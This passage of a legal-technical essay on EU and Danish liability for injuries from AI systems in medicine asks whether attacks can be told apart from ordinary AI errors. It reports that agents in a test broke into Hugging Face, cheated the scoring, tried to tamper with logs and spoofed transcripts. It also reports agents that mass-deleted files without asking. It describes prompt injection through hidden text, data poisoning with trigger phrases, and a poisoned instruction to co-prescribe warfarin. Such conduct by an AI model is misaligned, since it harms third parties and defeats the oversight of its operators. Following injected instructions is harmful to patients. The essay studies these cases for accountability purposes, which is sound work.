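Under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service becomes its manufacturer. If product safety law doesn't define what counts as substantial, Article 4(18) requires that the change alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and that it create a new hazard or increase the risk. A company that retrains a general chatbot to recommend doses would very probably meet both conditions.

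A company that has modified a product has a defence if the defect relates to a part that the modification didn't affect. The defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag. But retraining a model can change weights throughout it, so the company may struggle to show that any part was unaffected.

An attacker who secretly alters a hospital's system doesn't become a manufacturer in this sense, because the directive covers only supply and first use in the course of a commercial activity. Treating the attacker as a manufacturer would help the victim little anyway. The original manufacturer can argue that a change outside its control caused the defect, and the victim must then argue that the product should have resisted the change.

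Recital 40 applies the same principles to software updates and to AI systems that continue to learn. A substantially modified product counts as a new product from the moment of the change, and a new ten-year period starts under Article 17. An insulin device sold in 2025 might therefore come under the 2024 directive if the manufacturer substantially changes it in 2027. Victims could then rely on the new rules despite the earlier sale, but manufacturers will argue that their updates were minor.

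### Denmark and the deadline

Member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026. According to *Transposition Time Updates*, a survey of the Nordic countries by the law firm CMS, the consultation on the Danish justice ministry's January draft closed in early February. The Prime Minister's Office scheduled the bill for the first half of March. It is unclear whether the government kept to this plan, and nothing confirms that Parliament had passed the act by early December.

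Medicoindustrien's *Høringssvar vedr. høring over forslag til lov om produktansvar* (2026), the medical device industry's response, notes that the draft rules largely cover its members' software as well as their physical products. Lif's *Høringssvar til forslag til lov om produktansvar* (2026), the pharmaceutical industry's response, asks the ministry not to undermine a Danish system that it says works well. The directive itself poses little threat to patient compensation, since recital 11 does not affect compensation schemes outside liability law.

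The Danish draft keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects. In Finland, a working group proposed that the country continue to exclude it, according to the justice ministry (Justitieministeriet, 2026). Article 18 makes this easier for Finland than it would be for Denmark, because a state may keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that introduces a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of products and justify it by the public interest. Denmark could perhaps do so for AI in medical devices, but not for all products. A person injured by a hidden trigger that no test could find might then be compensated in Finland but not in Denmark.

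Other countries were at different stages. The German Bundestag passed its act in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed the government's bill on 19 November, but Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed start date, more than three weeks after the deadline. Januschewsky reports that, five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet submitted a bill to parliament.

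If Denmark is late, a victim can't rely directly on the new presumptions when suing a manufacturer, because under settled EU case law a directive binds the member states and doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. The Act of 1989 continues to apply to new products until Parliament replaces it, and the courts have to interpret the Act in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

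That would be enough for some of the new rules. Danish law already makes a manufacturer pay in full when a third party contributed to the damage. Danish judges are free to decide how much evidence they need, so they could reach much the same results as under Article 10. The exception for updates is more difficult, because the Act exempts a manufacturer if the defect probably wasn't there at the start. Software that isn't part of a physical product is also uncertain, since a court would have to interpret the word "movable" very broadly.

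Victims are in a stronger position against public bodies, because people can often rely on a clear provision of a directive against the state. For example, a patient injured by software that a Danish region developed might be able to rely on the directive against the region.

A victim who loses her case because Denmark implemented the directive late could claim compensation from the state. The EU Court of Justice recognised this kind of liability in its 1991 *Francovich* judgment, after Italy failed to implement a directive protecting employees of insolvent companies. The victim would have to show that the directive was meant to give her a right and that the delay caused her loss, which means proving that she would have won under the new rules. The Commission can also take a late state to court and ask for a fine, but the victim would receive none of it.

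## Can safety and security failures be told apart in AI systems?

When an injured person has to prove that equipment failed or that a product was defective, the task is harder if nobody can tell whether somebody attacked the AI system or it made a mistake. The claim that safety and security failures can't be separated in AI could mean that no definition separates them, that they have the same causes inside the system, or that an investigator can't tell them apart afterwards.

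A house fire shows why these are separate claims. Arson differs from an accident by definition, because someone intended the fire. But an arsonist may use a faulty heater that could have started a fire by itself, so both fires can have the same physical cause. If the heater burns up, the investigator may never find out whether the fire was arson, even if someone set it deliberately.

For AI systems, the definition holds up fairly well and the causes overlap in part. The investigator often has the worst problem.

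### Intention as the dividing line

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want to keep safety and security separate, and they too distinguish them by intention. When a system misreads an X-ray, they see a safety problem if the cause was a flaw in the image and a security problem if the cause was somebody poisoning the training data. They treat prompt injection as a security problem.

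Their best argument uses the example of sending a message. Noise on the line may garble the message, so the sender adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which the receiver recalculates to detect changes. An attacker can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so protecting against attacks requires a code that depends on a secret key. Noise and attacks can both leave the receiver with a wrong message, but a checksum protects only against noise.

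Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, argue that anyone who manages AI risks has to deal with both safety and security. They still distinguish the two, but differently. For them, safety means preventing harm that a system does to the world around it, and security means protecting the system itself from attackers. In the case of the referral letter, the takeover of the dosing system would be a security failure and the patient's bleed a safety failure, so a single attack can get both labels. Lin and colleagues slip into this usage when they call the crash of a hijacked car a safety failure, although the hijacker may have intended it.

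The case for handling safety and security together is largely that people who focus on one can overlook the other. Device makers in the United States already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Ordinary testing can also mislead. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses may occur every time for an attacker who knows about it. They also warn that Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security, which can confuse negotiations. Danish has the same problem, since *sikkerhed* means both.

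The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Lin and colleagues also want a common framework for managing both kinds of risk. They differ mostly over how to organise research and regulation. Neither paper gives a reason to think intention is meaningless as a dividing line between safety and security, because intention is a fact about people and doesn't depend on how the software works.

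Some cases are borderline, as Qi and colleagues admit. Some people feed a chatbot strange inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016, and can cause harm without meaning to. Because they interfere deliberately, these cases are closer to security failures. The law has long dealt with people who intended an act but not the damage it caused.

### Instructions and data in the same text

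Databases once had a weakness much like prompt injection. If someone typed a command into a website form, the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending their own commands separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C warns against expecting a similar solution for language models, which have no separate channel for data. He compares such a model to a deputy whom a stranger can always talk into using his keys, and thinks developers may never fully fix the problem.

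A hospital's dosing system should take into account instructions in letters such as "Stop the blood thinner five days before surgery", so the hospital can't prevent attacks by telling the system to ignore every instruction in a letter. An attacker exploits the system's ability to pick up these instructions. The same ability leads to errors without an attacker when the system applies an instruction from last year or one meant for another patient.

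Software agents have similar trouble with installation guides. They tend to follow whatever a project's README file says, since that is part of the job, and they can't reliably tell a harmless step from a malicious one, according to *You Told Me to Do It* (2026). The attacks worked about equally well wherever the malicious instruction appeared in the file. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who weren't the agents' owners asked them for things directly, and the agents complied with most of the requests, including one that disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious.

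There is a good case that prompt injection and innocent misreading have a common cause, but the overlap is not complete, because developers can reduce one without reducing the other. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed how a model represents text internally. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. ASIDE rotates the arrow for every token in the data, so the word "double" gets a different representation in a letter than in the hospital's own instructions. Models trained this way separated instructions from data much better and resisted prompt injection better, without any special safety training.

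A model like this might ignore a hidden command to double the dose but would still accept a letter that stated the wrong dose as fact. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*. They wrote 500 hospital cases, showed 21 language models a genuine and an altered version of a medical guideline for each case, and asked which was more trustworthy. The models chose the altered version in 40.6 percent of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

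The models did worst when the alteration contained no command. They chose the altered guideline in 61.7 percent of cases when it lacked a drug warning and in 54.2 percent when it gave a wrong dose, but in 43.8 percent when it contained an overt command to prefer it. They were also right far more often when the genuine guideline came first (82.3 percent) than when it came second (36.7 percent).

A model that uses a guideline with a missing warning is relying on a false document, as a doctor might. This is not really a prompt injection, because the model isn't obeying any instruction. It is a security failure if an attacker deleted the warning and a safety failure if a clerk lost it while copying the file, but the model goes wrong in the same way in both cases. Omar and colleagues name outdated and corrupted data as a risk alongside deliberate manipulation.

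### Poisoned examples and altered weights

If an attacker tampers with ordinary software, for example by adding a line of code that doubles every insulin dose, an engineer who finds the line can see what it does. A large model instead has billions of weights, which training adjusts a little with each batch of examples. No single weight stands for "too much insulin in the evening", so an engineer has no equivalent line to find.

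The training process treats an attacker's example like any other. If nobody had broken into the insulin manufacturer's data but a faulty batch of sensors had reported evening readings that were too high, the next version of the model could have learned the same dangerous behaviour. The break-in and the sensor fault are different causes, but once training begins they affect the model in the same way.

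An attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document had some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

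In this study, 250 documents were enough to poison the largest models as well as the smallest, even though the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Those documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

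The study does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model give subtly bad insulin advice. Gibberish is a nuisance and easy to notice, and 13 billion weights is small for a language model today. However, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they further trained an existing model to answer harmful questions after a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

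Two of their smaller findings show why investigators may struggle to find evidence of an attack. The models behaved normally when a phrase merely resembled the trigger, so a tester who guesses nearly the right phrase sees nothing unusual. In one experiment, the trigger's effect also slowly faded when training continued on clean data, so a manufacturer that keeps improving its model may weaken evidence it doesn't know exists.

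An attacker can get the same result from a finished model by retraining it or by changing its standing instructions. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) covers both methods. In one test, the standing instructions contained an added line requiring the model to include ibuprofen and warfarin in every patient's drug list, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. An investigator can read that line in the standing instructions, but if the attacker had trained the same behavior into the weights, there would be no written instruction to find.

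### Missed tumours with and without an attack

Experiments on medical models show how little a single error reveals about its cause. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, gave four models medical images from 18 patients with confirmed tumours. They then hid instructions to describe the organ as healthy, either in the accompanying text or in the images themselves, sometimes in print too small or faint for a person to notice. The models missed many more tumours under attack, but they also missed a lot without one:

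| Model | Missed without attack | Missed under attack | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 2.2 |

The ratio in the last column measures how strongly a missed tumour points to an attack. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of an attack before the miss by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose one in a thousand such images carries a hidden instruction. Out of 100,000 images, GPT-4o would miss the tumour in 89 of the 100 attacked images and in about 22,000 of the rest. About one in 250 of the missed tumours would therefore be in an attacked image.

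Even finding the hidden instruction wouldn't prove that the attack caused the miss. Claude 3 Opus missed 35 percent of the tumours without being attacked. If the attacks never improved its performance, about half of its misses under attack would have happened anyway. For GPT-4o the share is about a quarter. A patient who must show that the attack more likely than not caused the miss would therefore have a decent case if the model was GPT-4o, but the odds would be about even if it was Claude 3 Opus.

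These models date from 2024, and newer ones presumably miss fewer tumours. But fewer errors overall don't make attacks easier to recognise, because that depends on the ratio between errors with and without an attack. Good safeguards also reduce the number of successful attacks.

The kind of error can also help distinguish an attack from an ordinary failure. Lee and colleagues also ran 108 simulated patient conversations without an attack, and only 4 produced unsafe advice at the main decision. When they attacked three leading models of October 2025 through the patient's browser, the models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman in 14 of 15 conversations. None of the 15 conversations without an attack produced this advice. If a modern chatbot recommends thalidomide in pregnancy, there is therefore good reason to suspect an attack.

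The gap was smaller for opioids. When the simulated patients asked for follow-up advice, the models stuck to the bad recommendation in 18 of 36 attacked conversations, but they also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of 36 conversations that were not attacked, a ratio of only 1.8. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has reason to choose an error that the model might make anyway, such as the slightly excessive insulin dose in the second case.

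It can also be hard to say whether a model has failed at all. In the MPIB benchmark, by a different Lee and colleagues, AI models grade the harm in medical answers from 0 to 4, because an attack can succeed without causing much harm. For answers given after a doctored document, two other graders were compared with the main one on whether the answer was seriously harmful. One agreed in only 75 percent of cases and the other in 78.5 percent. If graders with the full question, the doctored document and a detailed scale disagree this often, a compensation body with an incomplete record will not find it easy to decide whether a model failed.

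### Attacks on defended systems

Current attack success rates depend so much on the test that a single figure is nearly meaningless. VentureBeat, citing figures Anthropic published in May 2026, reported that attackers took control of a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. The slightly older Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reported that when the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

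If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one success within 200 attempts would have been practically certain. Since it wasn't, some situations must be much harder to attack than others, and a hospital can't assume that its own is one of the harder ones.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which succeeded against the GPT-5.1 model in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. Defences are also improving. Anthropic described its Mythos 5.1 model as its most robust yet on an external test of attacks that hide instructions in documents. These results do not show that a defended system is immune, or that attacks on it will usually work.

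Better defences might help investigators indirectly by forcing attackers to make more failed attempts. An attacker who succeeds once in 200 attempts leaves up to 199 failures behind, while an honest mistake has no such trail. David C similarly advises operators to watch for failed calls to tools and other programs, which may reveal an attacker still refining the method. But an attacker who knows which model the hospital uses could practise on another copy, and those failures wouldn't appear on the hospital's system.

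### What investigators can recover

The best evidence of prompt injection is the injected text. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs and its use of tools. A technician can find the white text in the referral letter if the hospital kept the full input from the day of the injury, but may find no trace of the attack if it kept only the final dose.

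Even a complete log can make an attack look like the user's own input. In the thalidomide test, malicious code in the browser added the hidden instruction before the message left the patient's computer. The instruction would therefore appear in the chatbot operator's log as part of what the patient wrote. Any remaining evidence that someone else added it would be on the patient's computer.

Investigators can also rerun the model with and without the suspicious text. If the model doubles the dose in 90 of 100 runs with the text and in 2 of 100 without it, they have good evidence that the text caused the error. They need the model version, settings and documents that were in use when the error occurred, but the supplier may have replaced that version months ago. The test can show whether the text caused the error, but not who wrote it or why.

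METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to have much deeper access. Its list of what an independent inquiry into misbehaving AI agents would need, which The Decoder reported in 2026, includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This would suit the insulin case well, because the manufacturer could train one version with the suspicious records and one without, and compare their advice. It would be practical for a small model but very expensive for a large one, and the manufacturer would need to have kept the data.

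If the experiment worked, it would identify the harmful records, but it would not show whether someone had planted them. To find out, the investigators would need traces outside the model, such as a login to the data store from an unknown computer or an earlier backup with different readings.

Tampering after supply is often easier to detect. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The payment company could check its copy against the published fingerprint and see at once that the weights had changed. But many people retrain open models for legitimate reasons, so a different fingerprint doesn't prove bad intent, and it doesn't show what the new weights do. The fingerprint doesn't help with a poisoned update, because the poisoned version is the one the manufacturer released.

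Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps may not show investigators whether an attack caused an error, because an attack can make the steps wrong too. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) showed four models videos of operations with false text on the screen, such as a note that there was no bleeding. They asked the models to judge the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Without the false text, Gemini 2.5 Pro got all of these right. With it, the model was right about the individual features 73 to 90 percent of the time and about the bleeding itself 77 percent of the time.

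The attack thus changed the model's description of the video as well as its conclusion. An investigator who read the steps might see what looked like an ordinary mistake in judging blood flow. Gemini 2.5 Pro did occasionally warn that a label on the video didn't match the picture. Such a warning would be valuable evidence, but investigators can't count on getting one.

The explanations in the guideline experiment were no better. Omar and colleagues found that when the models chose an altered guideline, 67.2 percent of their explanations described the two versions as equivalent. Some explanations called the attacker's override command a "standardized protocol". An investigator who read only the explanations would usually conclude that there had been no attack.

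### Accidents that look like attacks

Text can mislead a model without anyone intending it. The dosing system might, for example, look up a guideline that the hospital withdrew two years ago. If the file is clearly marked as outdated, models usually avoid it. In the guideline experiment, they chose a version marked as archived in only 11.9 percent of cases. Without the mark, the old guideline looks just like one that an attacker has altered.

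An investigator may still be able to tell an accident from an attack here by examining the file's history, but not by examining the model. Comparing the text with the official archive would show whether it matches a real earlier version. If it does, an accident is more likely, though an attacker could also have restored the old version. If the text matches no official version, the edit log might show who changed it.

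Sometimes the user unknowingly sets off the failure with a harmless request, and there is no attacker. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer for a user. In one example, a user asks for a new account with limited rights on a server. The agent misunderstands and switches on password logins for everybody, which makes the whole server easier to break into.

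Jones and colleagues found such cases by having an AI system reword harmless instructions slightly, see what the agent did, and reword them again. Claude 4.5 Haiku did something harmful for up to 72.5 percent of the starting points in one group of tasks. The search was designed to find harmful behavior, so this figure doesn't describe everyday use. But an attacker could use the same kind of search to find a harmless-looking request that goes wrong, and then recommend it in an online forum. This would be a security failure by definition, but on the user's computer it would look exactly like the safety failures that Jones and colleagues describe.

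They read the agent's written reasoning to separate such misunderstandings from simple slips, like clicking Delete when it meant to click Save. They concede that this reasoning is an imperfect guide to what the model did, and the surgical videos give another reason for caution.

Agents can also make a small error much worse by themselves. *CONTRA* (2026) describes agents that responded to vague instructions by deleting large numbers of files or messages without asking first. One assistant sent a message to the wrong person and then sent many more emails about it. Mass deletion is a typical sign of sabotage in ordinary computer security, but it isn't strong evidence of an attacker when an AI agent did the deleting.

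### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, though no human had told them to. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them, each supposedly isolated, communicated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three outside investigators, the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. They also tried to tamper with logs.

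About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (2026), an account of the investigators' report. The agents apparently attacked to learn how the scoring system worked.

The incident is hard to classify under any definition based on intention. If only people can intend things, nobody intended the break-in, and it was a safety failure of OpenAI's agents. But Lin and colleagues define security as resistance to intentional attacks by adversaries, such as criminals, states, hackers and malicious insiders, and Hugging Face faced something that searched for weaknesses and exploited them like a hacker. It would be odd to say that the break-in did not involve Hugging Face's security.

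One solution is to classify the failure of each company's system separately. OpenAI's agents went wrong without anyone intending it, which is a safety failure. Hugging Face's defences failed against what looked like a deliberate attack. That is a security problem as Qi and colleagues use the term, because they consider what needed protection as well as who meant harm. This approach is more convincing than arguing about whether the agents had real intentions. But it means that a single event can be a safety failure for one company and a security problem for another, so nobody can classify the event without first specifying the system.

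The causes are also mixed. Some agents presumably joined because of what others had written on the board, and so acted on a stranger's text, much as the dosing system did with the referral letter. But the text came from copies of similar systems with the same aim, and no outsider had planted it.

Access to the agents' messages and transcripts was decisive in determining whether a person had ordered the attack on Hugging Face. These records belonged to OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's logs alone could hardly have settled the question, because an intruding agent and a human hacker with good tools may leave the same traces. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to form their own view of how the agents had behaved.

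noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so an investigator who trusted every transcript would sometimes have been wrong. A region or an injured patient would rarely get six days to investigate inside an AI company, and a small manufacturer might have no transcripts to examine.

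## Testing the Danish and EU rules on three attacked AI systems

Since investigators often can't tell an attack from a mistake, it is tempting to rely on a rule that makes the difference irrelevant. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja praised Danish law for this in the case of surgical robots. Carried over to AI systems, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Compensation depends only on whether the equipment failed.
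2. An AI system has failed if somebody has successfully attacked it.
3. The patient can show that it failed without knowing the cause.
4. The patient therefore gets compensation even if nobody ever finds the attacker.

This works well for a robot arm that jerks into an artery but less well for AI, mainly because a wrong answer may be one of the few mistakes the system normally makes rather than a sign that it failed.

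The argument also applies only to Danish patient compensation. Under the EU directive, the victim has to show that the product was defective. That depends partly on how well the manufacturer protected it, so the cause of the failure matters from the start.

### Software as equipment

The Danish rule on equipment failure doesn't mention software. The Danish master's thesis *Anvendelse og udbredelse af kunstig intelligens i medicobranchen og sundhedssektoren* (Iversen and Højsager, 2019) argues that AI used in treatment should count as equipment. Past decisions have applied the rule to catheters, surgical staplers, hip prostheses, X-ray machines and the saddle of an exercise bike. Health ministry guidance from 1992 left out ordinary parts of a building, such as lifts, and long-term implants that support natural organs.

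If a bicycle saddle counts as equipment, it would be odd to exclude a program that calculates doses. Iversen and Højsager found no decision on AI, and a region could argue that everything on the list is a physical object. But the program runs on the hospital's computers, which are certainly apparatus, so the patient could argue that the hospital's apparatus produced the wrong dose.

The region might also argue that a recommendation is a medical judgement and so falls under the specialist rule. Iversen and Højsager similarly contrast an MRI scanner, which produces a picture for a doctor to interpret, with an AI system that can replace the doctor. The contrast is real, but the wording of the equipment-failure rule doesn't depend on it. A thermometer that shows 37 degrees when the patient's temperature is 40 has failed, even though it only supplies information.

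The 1992 guidance could also help the hospital patient because, as Iversen and Højsager report, it extends the rule to poor maintenance, poor instruction at the hospital and mistakes in operating the machine. A hospital that lets its dosing system read invisible text may have set it up badly, even if the software worked exactly as designed. The boundary with the specialist rule isn't sharp, though, because Iversen and Højsager cite the same passage for the view that operating mistakes may fall under that rule.

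Iversen and Højsager also ask whether EU law allows the equipment-failure rule. The 1985 directive left room for special liability rules that already existed when the member states received it, but Denmark adopted this one in 1991. In case C-495/10, however, the EU Court of Justice accepted that hospitals may be strictly liable for defective products they use on patients, because a hospital is not part of the chain that makes and sells the product. The condition is that the directive remains effective. Iversen and Højsager worry that patients injured by AI will often prefer to claim from the region, where proof is easier, and that the region may then pay for injuries caused by a manufacturer's defective product. This concern about incentives is fair, but it is a weak reason to think the rule unlawful, since both the patient and the region can still pursue the manufacturer.

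### When a wrong answer is a failure

The drafters of the Danish scheme faced a similar problem with the word "injury". *Patientforsikring* (von Eyben, 1993), a treatise by a lawyer who advised the ministry on the original Act, explains that strict liability is simple for cars because a traffic accident is easy to recognise. In medicine, patients are ill before treatment starts, so strict liability doesn't help until someone defines which bad outcomes count as injuries. Someone also has to define which wrong answers from an AI system count as failures.

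A region could argue that a dosing system isn't broken just because it makes an error within its known error rate. Doctors use a blood test knowing that it misses one infection in fifty, and a single miss doesn't mean the test is broken.

Suppose the system drafts a harmful dose for 2 patients in 100 when it works normally and for 5 in 100 when someone attacks it. If the attack never corrects a mistake, 2 of the 5 harmful drafts would have been harmful anyway, and 3 are due to the attack. If every harmful error counts as a failure, all 5 patients have a claim, and nobody has to work out which of them were harmed because of the attack.

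If ordinary errors don't count, each patient has to show that she was one of the three the attack harmed. If the error rates are the only evidence, the probability is 60 percent for each patient. That is more likely than not, so all five would get compensation, including the two whom the attack didn't harm.

Now suppose the attack raises the error rate to only 3.5 percent. The attack then accounts for 1.5 of every 3.5 harmful drafts, or 43 percent, and nobody gets compensation. In general, an attack has to more than double the error rate before its victims can win on the rates alone. Strangely, this means that the worse the system was before the attack, the harder it is for victims to get compensation. If a system made harmful errors in 0.5 percent of cases, the attack only has to push the rate above 1 percent, but if it made them in 10 percent of cases, the rate has to exceed 20 percent.

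The calculation also assumes that the patients know the attack affected their own drafts. If the attacker reached 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients and nobody knows which, the system produces 50 harmful drafts among those 1,000 and 180 among the rest. The attack caused only 30 of these 230 drafts, or 13 percent, so every claim fails.

Much therefore depends on which errors Danish law treats as failures. The wording gives the broad reading some support, because the Danish word *fejl* can mean both a fault in a thing and a mistake. Nørby and Krems also wrote that the rule covers every form of equipment failure. But the Act requires a *fejl* "in" the equipment, which suggests that the machine itself must be faulty, not just one of its answers.

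The broad reading would also favour patients treated by AI systems. A patient harmed by a doctor's mistake can't use the specialist rule if an experienced specialist might have made the same mistake, but a patient harmed by that mistake from an AI system would get compensation automatically. Iversen and Højsager raise a related objection to strict liability for manufacturers, who might have to pay for errors that no competent doctor could have avoided.

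As a middle course, the Association could reasonably treat an answer as a failure if no competent doctor would have given it, however good the system is on average. This would cover a doubled dose of blood thinner without the patient having to prove an attack, but not an insulin dose that is slightly too high, which is the kind of error a careful attacker would choose.

### Ways around the error rate

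One reply is to judge the system against the performance its maker declared. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If a manufacturer has promised at most 2 harmful drafts in 100 and the hospital finds 5, it is natural to say the system has failed.

But this takes a lot of data. A sound system with a 2 percent error rate will, by chance, produce five or more harmful drafts in about one of every twenty batches of 100. In a batch of 1,000, where 20 harmful drafts are expected, 50 could hardly be due to chance. A performance standard could therefore expose a poisoned update that reaches thousands of users, but not an instruction hidden in a single letter.

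Even with enough data, the standard shows only that the system as a whole was worse than promised. The individual patient still has to show that her injury was caused by the extra errors, not the ones the manufacturer declared, so the 60 percent figure matters again. Manufacturers could also protect themselves by declaring a high error rate, although that would make the product harder to sell.

A presumption in the patient's favour deals with this better. *Patientskadeersättning i den artificiella intelligensens tidsålder* (Sitell, 2025), a Swedish thesis on AI that analyses mammograms, concludes that patients will find it very difficult to prove that such a system was faulty and that the fault injured them. It proposes adding a presumption to the Swedish Patient Injury Act and letting courts order manufacturers to hand over logs and technical documents. In the example, all the patients with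 harmful drafts, including those whose chance was only 43 percent, would get compensation unless the other side could show that a particular draft would have been wrong anyway.

The drawback is that the scheme would pay for some injuries that the attack didn't cause. That seems acceptable, since these patients also received harmful doses, and the party that ran the system is better able to investigate it.

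The Danish Act has no such presumption. The closest thing is a possibility that Andersen (2019) discusses in a thesis on proof in patient compensation cases. According to the preparatory works, the authorities may relax the proof of causation further in doubtful cases if somebody clearly made a mistake in the treatment. A patient might rely on this if the hospital had ignored a warning about hidden text. It's less useful if the hospital did everything right, which is when patients most need a no-fault rule.

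The third reply, comparing the attacked system with a clean copy, is the most accurate when it is possible. The 60 percent is an average over many patients, and the comparison can give a figure for each one. Suppose investigators run both versions 100 times on one patient's record, and the clean copy drafts a harmful dose twice and the attacked one 90 times. The attack then accounts for 88 of the 90 harmful drafts, or 98 percent. Another patient at the same hospital, treated during the same attack, may have a record so confusing that the clean copy drafts a harmful dose 40 times and the attacked one 50 times. The probability that the attack caused her harmful draft is only 20 percent.

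In all three cases, a clean copy could exist for comparison. Investigators could delete the white text from the referral letter, go back to the insulin device's previous version, or download the payment model's original weights from the developer. But the Association would need experts to run the comparison.

### Showing a failure without knowing its cause

People can often see that a computer system has failed long before they know why. Motzfeldt and Waage (2026), in *Fra Hammurabis lov til strukturudvalget for domstolene*, give the example of EFI, a system that the Danish tax authorities introduced in 2013 to collect public debts. EFI collected some debts unlawfully, and the authorities shut it down. In 2017 the government asked a commission to find out whether anybody should be held responsible. The commission was still working in 2025, when it announced an 85-chapter report for 2026.

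People could see that EFI had failed by comparing what it did with the law, without needing those 85 chapters. An AI system's failure can be seen the same way if a wrong answer is itself a failure. For example, a doctor can compare the drafted dose with the correct one, and the patient doesn't need to know anything about hidden text.

If ordinary errors don't count as failures, the patient has to show that something abnormal happened. The best way to do so is to compare how the system handles the letter with how it handles a clean copy. But somebody must find the hidden instruction before anyone can make a clean copy, so the patient's evidence that the system failed would also be her evidence of why it failed. A narrow definition of failure therefore hurts patients twice, because fewer errors count and because patients need the investigation that a no-fault rule was supposed to spare them.

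Courts also find it difficult to investigate. Motzfeldt and Waage point out that judges are lawyers who depend on the facts presented by the parties and experts, and that the chain of companies behind an AI system may be so long that it's almost impossible to see where a flaw came from. They suggest that Denmark consider a specialised court for AI cases, modelled on the Maritime and Commercial High Court, which has combined judges with business experts since 1862. Such a court might help people who sue a manufacturer, but it wouldn't help patients with claims before the Association unless the scheme got similar expertise.

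### Missed diagnoses

The definition of failure matters most when an AI system misses a disease, because patients can then use only the specialist rule and the equipment-failure rule. Missed diagnoses are common, although until now it has almost always been a person who missed the disease. In a May 2021 letter to the health ministry, Patienterstatningen reported that 3,194 of the 10,176 claims it had accepted since 2017 (31 percent) concerned missed or delayed diagnoses. The figures left out claims under the equipment-failure rule, partly because there were extremely few.

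Suppose a hidden instruction makes an imaging system describe an organ with a tumour as healthy. If the Association regards this as an ordinary error, the patient has to show that an experienced specialist would have found the tumour. She can do this if the tumour was obvious, and she doesn't have to mention the attack. If the tumour was faint, she gets nothing, although the system would have found it without the attack.

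The specialist rule compares the treatment with what an experienced specialist would have done, and von Eyben lists compensation without anybody being liable as a basic feature of the scheme. Iversen and Højsager's objection is therefore unconvincing. They think the rule can't apply when an autonomous system causes the injury, because a machine can't be legally liable.

Sitell asks what "experienced specialist" should mean when people are no longer the only ones who analyse the images, and she suggests adapting the standard. This could matter a great deal to victims of attacks. Suppose a system finds 95 of 100 tumours, while good radiologists find 85. An attack lowers the system's performance to 85, and it now misses the same tumours as the radiologists would. The attack has harmed ten more patients, who cannot use the specialist rule if the specialist is human but could if the standard were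 a specialist with a working AI system.

The higher standard has some basis. Iversen and Højsager suggest that a region might eventually be liable for not using technology that is better than its doctors. If so, it would be odd for the region to owe no compensation when it used the technology and somebody sabotaged it.

### The hospital's dosing system

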